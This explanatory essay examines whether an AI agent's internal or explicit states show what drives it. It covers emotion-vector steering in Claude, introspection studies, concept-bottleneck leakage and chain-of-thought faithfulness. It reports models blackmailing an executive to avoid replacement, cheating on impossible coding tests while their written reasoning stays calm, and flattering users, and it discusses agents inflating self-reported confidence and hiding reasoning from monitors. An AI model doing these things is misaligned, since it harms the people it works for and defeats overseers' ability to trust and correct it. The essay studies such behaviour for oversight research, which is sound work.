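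To test whether the vectors affect choices, the researchers had Claude choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by an average of 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added.

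### Steering "desperate" and "calm"

Two further tests concern serious misbehaviour. In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads emails showing that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognises the scenario as a test so often that it does not blackmail anyone.

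In the other experiment, the model has to write code that passes tests that are impossible to pass without cheating. One task is to add up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The numbers in the tests are evenly spaced, so the model can cheat by writing code that checks a few of them and applies a formula. This code would pass the tests but give wrong totals for some other lists.

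Sofroniew and colleagues measured steering strength relative to the average length of an activation, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long. At that strength, they found:

| Behaviour | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "calm" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in one scenario | 22% | 72% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheating on the list task | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

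Anthropic's summary reports the 22% as an average over several scenarios, but the paper reports it for one. Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as the strength of "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to 10% as the strength of "calm" increased over the same range.

Vectors of the same size had opposite effects, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain these changes. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Adding moderate anger increased blackmail, but with strong anger the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which the researchers didn't count as blackmail. Strongly reducing "calm" often had the same result, so a lower blackmail rate doesn't always mean better behaviour.

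Adding "calm" doesn't make the model safer in every way. In a separate test, adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to flatter users or agree with false claims, and subtracting them made it harsher. With more "loving", it encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters.

Steering shows that these directions can change behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about how much they contribute when nobody intervenes. The fall from 22% to 0% suggests that the normal level of "desperate" matters, though subtracting a vector might also push the model into a state it wouldn't reach by itself. Blackmail was also more common with prompt versions that produced higher "desperate" scores before the model replied. There were only six versions, and Sofroniew and colleagues say other factors are certainly involved.

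The most worrying result for an inspector is that a model with a strengthened "desperate" vector could cheat while its written reasoning stayed composed. Weakening the "calm" vector left clearer signs, such as outbursts in capital letters. An inspector who read only the text would miss some cases that a probe could catch. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors during use and sending extreme cases for review, but they haven't tested such a monitor. It would have to distinguish a desperate agent from one reading about desperation, because the "desperate" vector also responds when the executive begs a colleague to keep his secret.

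### A concept or a state of the agent

Sofroniew and colleagues call this pattern "functional emotions", meaning that Claude behaves as a person with the emotion might and that an internal representation of the emotion helps cause the behaviour. They do not claim that Claude feels anything.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even this claim is too strong. They don't require a body or conscious feeling, but they say emotions have two functions: interpreting a situation in context and reorganising how the agent deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares an animal to escape, and these effects last long enough to shape an episode of behaviour. They think Claude shows part of the first function but not the second.

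They also question the interpretation, because each of Claude's emotions has one consistent vector, whereas brain studies find that instances of the same human emotion vary considerably. A consistent vector seems to them more like the meaning of a word than an emotion. But averaging 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories differ, so the method can't show that every instance of fear looks the same inside Claude.

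Their objection about reorganisation is stronger. The steering tests measured what Claude chose and wrote, not whether desperation changed what it attended to or how long it deliberated. Goldenberg and Gross also claim that no such changes occur, because the network's computation has a fixed structure. But a fixed structure doesn't rule them out, since what a language model draws on from earlier text depends on its activations. Researchers could test for such changes by steering "afraid" and checking whether the model relies more on threatening parts of the prompt, and for how long.

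By this standard, some cognitive architectures come closer to having emotions than Claude does. The Soar maze agent uses appraisals to choose what to attend to, and its mood affects when it gives up. Its designers built in both effects, so the effects are easy to verify but provide little evidence about whether they would arise without a designer.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that Claude has a limited functional organisation of emotion but denies that this makes the emotion Claude's own. A model can represent fear while attributing it to a character in a novel. Steering doesn't show whose fear it is, because a text-predicting model has to use the concept of fear to write about anyone who is afraid. Zare thinks evidence of an agent's own affect would have to reflect that agent's history and circumstances, not only what it learned about emotions from human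 writing.

Zare then distinguishes three levels. At the first, emotion concepts affect what the system does. At the second, the system also regulates something its continued operation depends on, such as a battery. At the third, it has a continuous history and a model of itself that connects past events to lasting values. Zare thinks a system could have an emotional character, such as courage, only at the third level. Zare places current language models at the first level and some simple robots at the second.

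One of Sofroniew and colleagues' examples falls between the first two levels. Far into a coding session, the "desperate" score rose when Claude wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The limit was real and concerned Claude's own work, but the score rose as Claude wrote about the limit. Zare argues that a model can ignore or contradict a description in later text, whereas an empty battery stops the robot regardless of what the robot represents. Sofroniew and colleagues also chose this example from transcripts with especially high scores, so it doesn't show how regularly the "desperate" score follows the model's actual resources.

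Outcomes can show whether an agent's confidence is calibrated, but Zare points out that no similar fact would make an emotion score correct. A person can judge only whether the emotion fits the situation, and that judgment requires a standard from outside the network.

### Can a model detect its own states?

If a model could reliably report its internal states, an inspector might not need probes. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey added a vector representing a concept to a Claude model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". The model sometimes detected the injection, and it rarely reported one when there was none. Zare describes this ability as unreliable and sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

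In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that such results don't yet establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, they require the report to depend on privileged access, meaning internal information that nobody could get from the input alone. The report must also come from a representation about another representation, such as "something has altered my normal state", rather than from a simple reaction to that state.

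The two-unit layer shows why the second condition is hard to test. Suppose a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is longer than 8. A desperate story produces the activation (5, 5), which has a length of about 7.1, so the rule prints nothing. Steering that activation by 2 gives (6.2, 6.6), which has a length of about 9.1, so the rule prints the message. The report is correct, but the rule would print the same message for an unusual text that produced an activation longer than 8 without steering.

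Singh and colleagues built a control for this, a "gaslight" condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept but the researchers leave its activations unchanged. They used open models because Lindsey's model isn't available outside Anthropic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced the original pattern when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", but both also frequently labelled the gaslight prompts as injections.

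The researchers then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama performed near chance and mostly answered "injection". Qwen usually answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result and then failed when given three options. At best, these models seem to detect that something is unusual, not that someone has changed their activations. The experiment does not show whether Claude would do better.

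Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its own activations. In one, Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, and learned from examples to predict which of two groups its activation for each description fell into. A simple classifier that saw only the input, before the network had processed it, did at least as well. When the researchers created labels unrelated to the text's meaning, Llama's accuracy fell close to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

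In another experiment, models predicted how strongly they would favour a fact they had learned over a false one in the prompt. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B chose the correct category out of three 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only the names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", scored 48% to 57%, so the models could have reached their scores by learning which names tend to go with which label, without access to their own activations.

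The same doubt applies to stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues call Gemma's assessment "second-order" because it is separate from the process that produces the answer. Singh and colleagues reserve the term for a representation about another representation. Gemma's answer was in the prompt as text, so the model could have judged it as it would judge anyone's answer. To establish privileged access, researchers would have to show that Gemma's rating contains information about its own performance that an equally knowledgeable model couldn't get from the same question and answer.

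### A workspace found and a workspace built

A model can report an internal state only if information about that state reaches whatever produces its words. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, describes a similar limit in people. Many specialised processes work in parallel, but only a little information at a time becomes available to all of them, including those that control speech.

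Stan Franklin and colleagues built an architecture called LIDA around this theory. In each cycle, small programs bring forward pieces of information that compete for attention. LIDA broadcasts the winner to its other modules, which use it to learn and to choose an action. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported finding a workspace-like set of representations in a language model, which the model can put into words.

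LIDA's code specifies where the broadcast happens, so an engineer can log every broadcast. In a language model, an analyst has to find the representations and show that they function as a workspace, for instance by changing one and checking whether several unrelated tasks change with it. The model also may not report a representation, even if it could put it into words. Its transcript can therefore omit something that affects its behaviour, as the runs with more "desperate" show, whereas a log of LIDA's broadcasts contains everything that won the competition.

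## Does the explicit state show what drives the agent?

An engineer who wants to know how sure an agent is can look up a variable that its designer named "confidence", or search the neural activations of its language model for a direction that tracks confidence. The two methods compare as follows:

| | Explicit variable | Learned representation |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes its meaning | The designer, by choosing the name and writing the code that computes and uses the value | Training; an analyst proposes an interpretation afterwards |
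| How an inspector reads it | By looking up the entry | By recording activations and applying a probe |
| Must behaviour pass through it? | Only if the code makes the decision depend on it | Not necessarily, because other activations may contain the same information |
| What it leaves out | Everything the designer didn't name, including the workings of any neural network the agent uses | Everything the analyst didn't look for |
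| How an engineer edits it | By overwriting the entry | By adding a vector, which may disturb other features |
| How it scales | Each entry stays easy to read, but someone has to name them all and work out how thousands of rules combine | A program can record every activation, but each interpretation needs its own tests |

The explicit variable is easier to read and edit. Whether it helps an inspector predict the agent depends mostly on the third row.

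### The case for readable agents

In 2023, programs such as AutoGPT began running language models in a loop, with the model setting its own subgoals, searching the web and saving notes. Herd (2023), in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, argues that such agents could be easier to keep safe than other advanced AI, because they take their goals and do much of their planning in English. A person could give an agent several goals, including avoiding harm and accepting correction, and read how it balances them. A programmer could also have the agent ask for inspection whenever it considers a plan that might conflict with those goals or remove it from human control.

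Herd also argues that companies will probably build these agents anyway, so getting the safety benefit would take little extra work, whereas many other proposals need training methods that nobody has a commercial reason to adopt. A forum page called *Chain of thought alignment* adds that a person or a monitoring program could read and edit what such an agent has stored in memory.

The design of these agents gives the argument some support. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model by itself as a memory-less function, so anything it needs in a later call has to pass through text that the harness stores. If a plan takes 300 calls, the harness has to pass it on as text 299 times, and an inspector can read it each time.

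Herd concedes that some of a language model's thinking may not be visible. Training could push a model towards steganography, hiding messages in text that looks ordinary. Capable agents would also produce more text than anyone could read, so inspectors would need tools to find the dangerous parts. Herd offers all this as early thinking and reports no experiments.

The concession matters most for short decisions. A coding agent could settle on a way to cheat within one call, write the code and store only "all tests pass". It would not have to pass any information about the cheating to a later call.

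### Names that promise too much

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that AI researchers gave their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which summarizes McDermott's paper, describes them as names for what the programmer would like the program to do instead of what it does. Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's argument that a researcher who uses these names is assuming what he ought to prove, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott's remedy was to call the main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believed that it implemented part of understanding.

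Another of his examples is a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind. If "state of mind" is renamed "G1073", the program contains only a link between the word "happiness" and an arbitrary symbol. *Truly Part of You*, from Read the Sequences, gives a stricter test, which is to replace every name and see whether a stranger could work out what the symbols refer to.

The kitchen robot's "door" entry would do well on this test. A stranger could notice that the renamed entry changes whenever the refrigerator opens or shuts, and that the robot puts dishes away only when the entry has one of its two values. Springdrift's "desperation" would do less well, because a stranger would recover something useful from its formula, like "recent failures and rejections", but not desperation.

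Mitchell finds the same problem in the names of tests. Programs have beaten human scores on datasets named after reading comprehension and language understanding, sometimes by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. If an agent computed a variable called "reading competence" from such a test, the variable could record the agent's score accurately and still mislead anyone who relied on the name.

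Some designers still prefer human terms. Nolte and colleagues describe an argument that an agent's model of itself should use the vocabulary of everyday psychology, because people will think of the agent in those terms anyway and matching them should make it easier to predict and control. This works only if the variable behaves as its name suggests. Someone who reads "fear: 80%" will expect the agent to avoid something, and if it doesn't, their prediction will be worse than if the variable had been called "G0034".

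### Decisions that bypass the variable

A variable can have the right name and an accurate value without affecting anything. *Truly Part of You* quotes Wittgenstein's remark that a wheel isn't part of a mechanism if it can turn without moving anything else. Similarly, the label "concern" in Mikeda and Goertzel's conversational agent can change without affecting anything else in the agent.

An explicit state may also fail to reliably affect what a language model does. Suppose the purchasing agent's prompt contains "confidence: 40%" and an instruction to ask the operator when confidence is below 50%. The model may usually follow the instruction but ignore it when someone emails that the order is urgent. Signals inside a model can have the same weakness. Upreti and colleagues cite a test of sixteen models from eight laboratories as evidence that models may have information about their own reliability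 and still not use it when choosing actions.

A programmer could block this route by having the harness refuse every order when confidence is below 50%. But if the model supplies the number, it can get any order through by reporting 51%. The number would then depend on whether the model is trying to place the order, as well as on how likely the order is to be right. Researchers have studied a similar problem in detail in image classifiers built to force every decision through named variables.

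### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network split into two parts. In a model that identifies birds, the first part takes a photograph as input and gives a score between 0 and 1 to each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". The second part predicts the species from these scores alone. Engineers train the first part on photographs that people have labelled with the right concepts. They can train the two parts separately, or jointly to reduce a weighted sum of the errors in concepts and species.

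The bottleneck is an attempt to put explicit state inside a neural network. The designer names the scores, anyone can read them, and an expert can correct them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who sets the bone spur score to show that an X-ray contains them, which can change the diagnosis.

The scores can also contain information that their names don't mention, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the kitchen robot decides where food goes using a single concept, "round":

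| Food | Is it round? | Score for "round" | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabbage | Yes | 0.9 | Refrigerator |
| Onion | Yes | 0.8 | Cupboard |
| Celery | No | 0.2 | Refrigerator |
| Spaghetti | No | 0.1 | Cupboard |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the robot is always right about roundness. Roundness is useless for the task, because half the round foods and half the others belong in the refrigerator. But the second part of the network can learn that scores of 0.9 and 0.2 go with the refrigerator and 0.8 and 0.1 with the cupboard, and so never make a mistake. An inspector who saw a high score for "round" next to the decision to refrigerate the cabbage would wrongly conclude that the robot put it there because it was round.

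*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c is the yes-or-no concept and ĉ is the score. H is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. If the four foods are equally common, knowing whether a food is round leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about where it belongs, and knowing the score as well leaves none. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, the maximum when there are two possible places.

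### Why scores leak

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) shows that leakage doesn't need a contrived example. In one experiment, the task was to say whether a digit was odd or even. The concepts were deliberately meaningless: each recorded only which side of a randomly placed plane a digit's data fell on. One network learned to predict the concepts, and a second learned to predict odd or even from the first network's scores. For comparison, other networks learned from plain yes-or-no values. The scores always gave better predictions than the yes-or-no values, and with enough random concepts, most of the information in the original data passed through.

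This is partly because a score shows roughly how far a digit is from a plane, as well as which side it is on. Distances from enough planes fix the digit's position, much as distances to several masts locate a phone. Rounding the scores to yes or no removes the distances, but knowing which side of many planes a digit is on also narrows down its position. In the experiment, the yes-or-no values predicted whether a digit was odd or even more accurately as the researchers added concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls* concludes that even rounded concepts can contain more information than their designers intend. The researchers trained the two networks one after the other, so leakage doesn't depend on joint training either.

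Accurate concepts are therefore not enough, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) also argues. It proposes a check for leakage that starts with the concepts least correlated with the label. A simple classifier given only those concepts should predict the label poorly. If it does better with the network's concept scores than with the true concepts, the scores are leaking extra information about the label. The check then adds the remaining concepts one at a time and averages the performance gaps between the scores and the true concepts.

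*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four designs. One measure is how much more information a predicted concept contains about the label than the true concept does. The other is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do. Both are zero if nothing leaks:

| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
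| Concept embedding model, which gives each concept a list of numbers | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design has by far the lowest leakage score, and *Measuring What Matters* explains that the score is near zero because the design predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. An inspector who chose a network for its low leakage would therefore have picked the one whose concepts are least informative about its decisions.

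The differences among the other three designs are less certain because the figures come from a single training run of each. Leakage is also hard to measure. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to compute it, and they tested it mostly on artificial data.

### Is some leakage useful?

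Most researchers treat leakage as a defect. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states the usual view that leakage makes a network harder to interpret and harder to correct through its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees, because lists of concepts are almost never complete. A network that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly if it can use only the concepts on its list. Many designers already add a side channel that carries information from the image straight to the final prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the network stays accurate and its predictions still improve when an expert corrects the concepts, and proposes training for this directly by also penalising the errors a network makes after someone has set every concept to its true value.

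That trade-off is reasonable for a radiologist, who wants a better diagnosis, but worse for an inspector, who wants to know why the network reached its diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts prevents a full explanation whether or not the network leaks. This seems true of explaining the animal, but not of explaining the network's prediction. If the second part of the network receives only yes-or-no concepts, an inspector can reconstruct every prediction from them, including the mistakes about reptiles. Adding a side channel improves the predictions but makes this reconstruction impossible.

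The same choice would be harder with a bottleneck inside a language model, because the next word can depend on grammar, tone, a name from ten pages earlier or a rhyme, and no list of named concepts is likely to cover all of that. The model would have to write worse text, use a side channel or put extra information into its concept scores. A designer could still usefully force a single decision, such as whether to send an order, through named variables and leave the wording unconstrained.

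### The intervention test

An engineer can tell these failures apart with the overwriting test from the thermostat example, checking whether behaviour changes as the name predicts. The engineer can also change a value that should make no difference if the name is right, which helps to expose hidden information.

| Situation | Change that should matter | Change that shouldn't matter |
|---|---|---|
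| The variable works as named | Behaviour changes as the name predicts | No effect |
| The name is wrong | Behaviour changes in some other way, or at the wrong times | Possibly an effect |
| Decisions bypass the variable | No effect | No effect |
| The value contains hidden information | Unpredictable | Behaviour changes |

The food sorter's explicit state clearly does not show what drives its choices. With a score of 0.9, the cabbage is marked as round and the robot puts it in the refrigerator. If the score is lowered to 0.8, the cabbage is still marked as round, but the robot puts it in the cupboard. If the score is lowered to 0.2, the cabbage is marked as not round, but the robot puts it in the refrigerator, as it did at 0.9.

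Now take a rule-based version of the robot that retrieves "cabbage, refrigerator", stores a confidence of 0.9 and asks its owner whenever confidence is below 0.7. The engineer can run the test in four steps:

1. Pause the robot just before it decides and save its whole state.
2. Change the confidence to 0.3 and let it continue. It should ask its owner.
3. Restore the saved state, change the confidence to 0.95 and let it continue. It should put the cabbage away without asking.
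4. Repeat with other foods, and with the owner out of the house.

The robot may still not ask after the overwrite, which makes confidence look irrelevant even though the decision depended on it. This can happen if a rule that computes confidence from other entries writes 0.9 back before the decision, so the engineer has to switch that rule off. It can also happen if another rule read the 0.9 and stored "no need to ask" before the overwrite. The engineer can find both problems, and the threshold of 0.7, by reading the rules. As with the thermostat, passing the test wouldn't show that the 0.9 is calibrated.

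### The same test with a language model

If the robot runs on a language model, the harness might put "confidence: 90%" in the prompt. No rule states what the model will do with it, and its replies vary, so the engineer has to run each version many times. Suppose 100 runs of each give these invented results:

| Line in the prompt | Runs in which the robot asks its owner |
|---|---|
| confidence: 90% | 10 |
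| confidence: 30% | 40 |
| G0034: 90% | 11 |
| G0034: 30% | 12 |

If the number made no difference, the first two lines would rarely differ by more than about 12 runs by chance, so the 30-run gap is good evidence that the number affects the decision. The last two lines show that this effect depends on the word "confidence", because McDermott's renaming removes it. Renaming wouldn't remove the effect in a rule-based agent. The engineer should also try "confidence: 0.3" and "confidence: three in ten", which ought to give about the same result as 30%.

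Even if the displayed confidence affects the robot's behaviour, its influence may be minor. The engineer could test this by comparing easy and hard tasks while showing 90% for both. If the robot asks its owner in 5 of 100 runs on easy tasks and 60 of 100 on hard ones, most of its caution comes from the model's own assessment of the task, and the displayed confidence would be a poor guide to how the robot behaves.

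Changing only the variable can also create a prompt that contradicts itself. If the prompt says "confidence: 30%" above a log of twenty successes in a row, the model might ignore the number as a mistake, although it would act on the same number after real failures. Upreti and colleagues suggest tests that change the events instead, such as putting different kinds of error into a tool's output and checking whether the agent revises its plan. These tests avoid the contradiction but change several things at once, so an engineer who wants to know what the variable does needs both kinds. Upreti and colleagues leave the experiments to future work.

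### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text is readable and looks like an account of how the model reached its answer. It is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes that process.

McDermott's concern about names applies to this one too. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that the paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" explicitly left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", despite its title. Widely read technical reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 then adopted the term. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this usage dangerous. They argue that phrases like "reasoning trace" imply that the steps resemble a person's and show users how the model thinks.

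*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports experiments in which the intermediate text improved models' performance, and argues that the text can help even if it means nothing to a reader. It concludes that relying on this text for safety monitoring is unwise until there is more than circumstantial evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computation.

That warning is sound for anyone who treats the text as a complete account, but the text is still useful. Unlike a confidence value that a thermostat only displays, a chain of thought goes back into the model as input, so it can affect every later word. The intervention test can also help show whether it does so through its meaning. If the robot writes, "The dishes weigh 12 kilos and a shelf holds 10, so I need two shelves," an engineer can cut the text off before the conclusion, change 12 to 8 and let the model continue. If it now chooses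 one shelf, the written weight mattered. If it still chooses two, the text may have had no effect, or the model may have corrected the error using the weights in the original request. If rewording the sentence without changing its meaning changes the choice, the wording may contain something a reader can't see.

Editing an agent's written reasoning can't reveal a cause that the reasoning leaves out. To find such a cause, a researcher has to change something else and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In Anthropic's 2026 steering experiments, a model with a strengthened "desperate" vector could cheat while its written reasoning stayed composed. This shows that such omissions are possible, but not how common they are without steering.

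It should be harder for a model to keep leaving things out of its text when a task needs many steps, because it has to keep its intermediate results somewhere. A 2023 reply to Herd's post suggests that a single pass through a language model probably can't compute enough to be very dangerous by itself, though models have become much more capable since. If the point still holds, a monitor that reads the text is more likely to catch an agent that plans a break-in over several hours than one that quietly special-cases a failing test.
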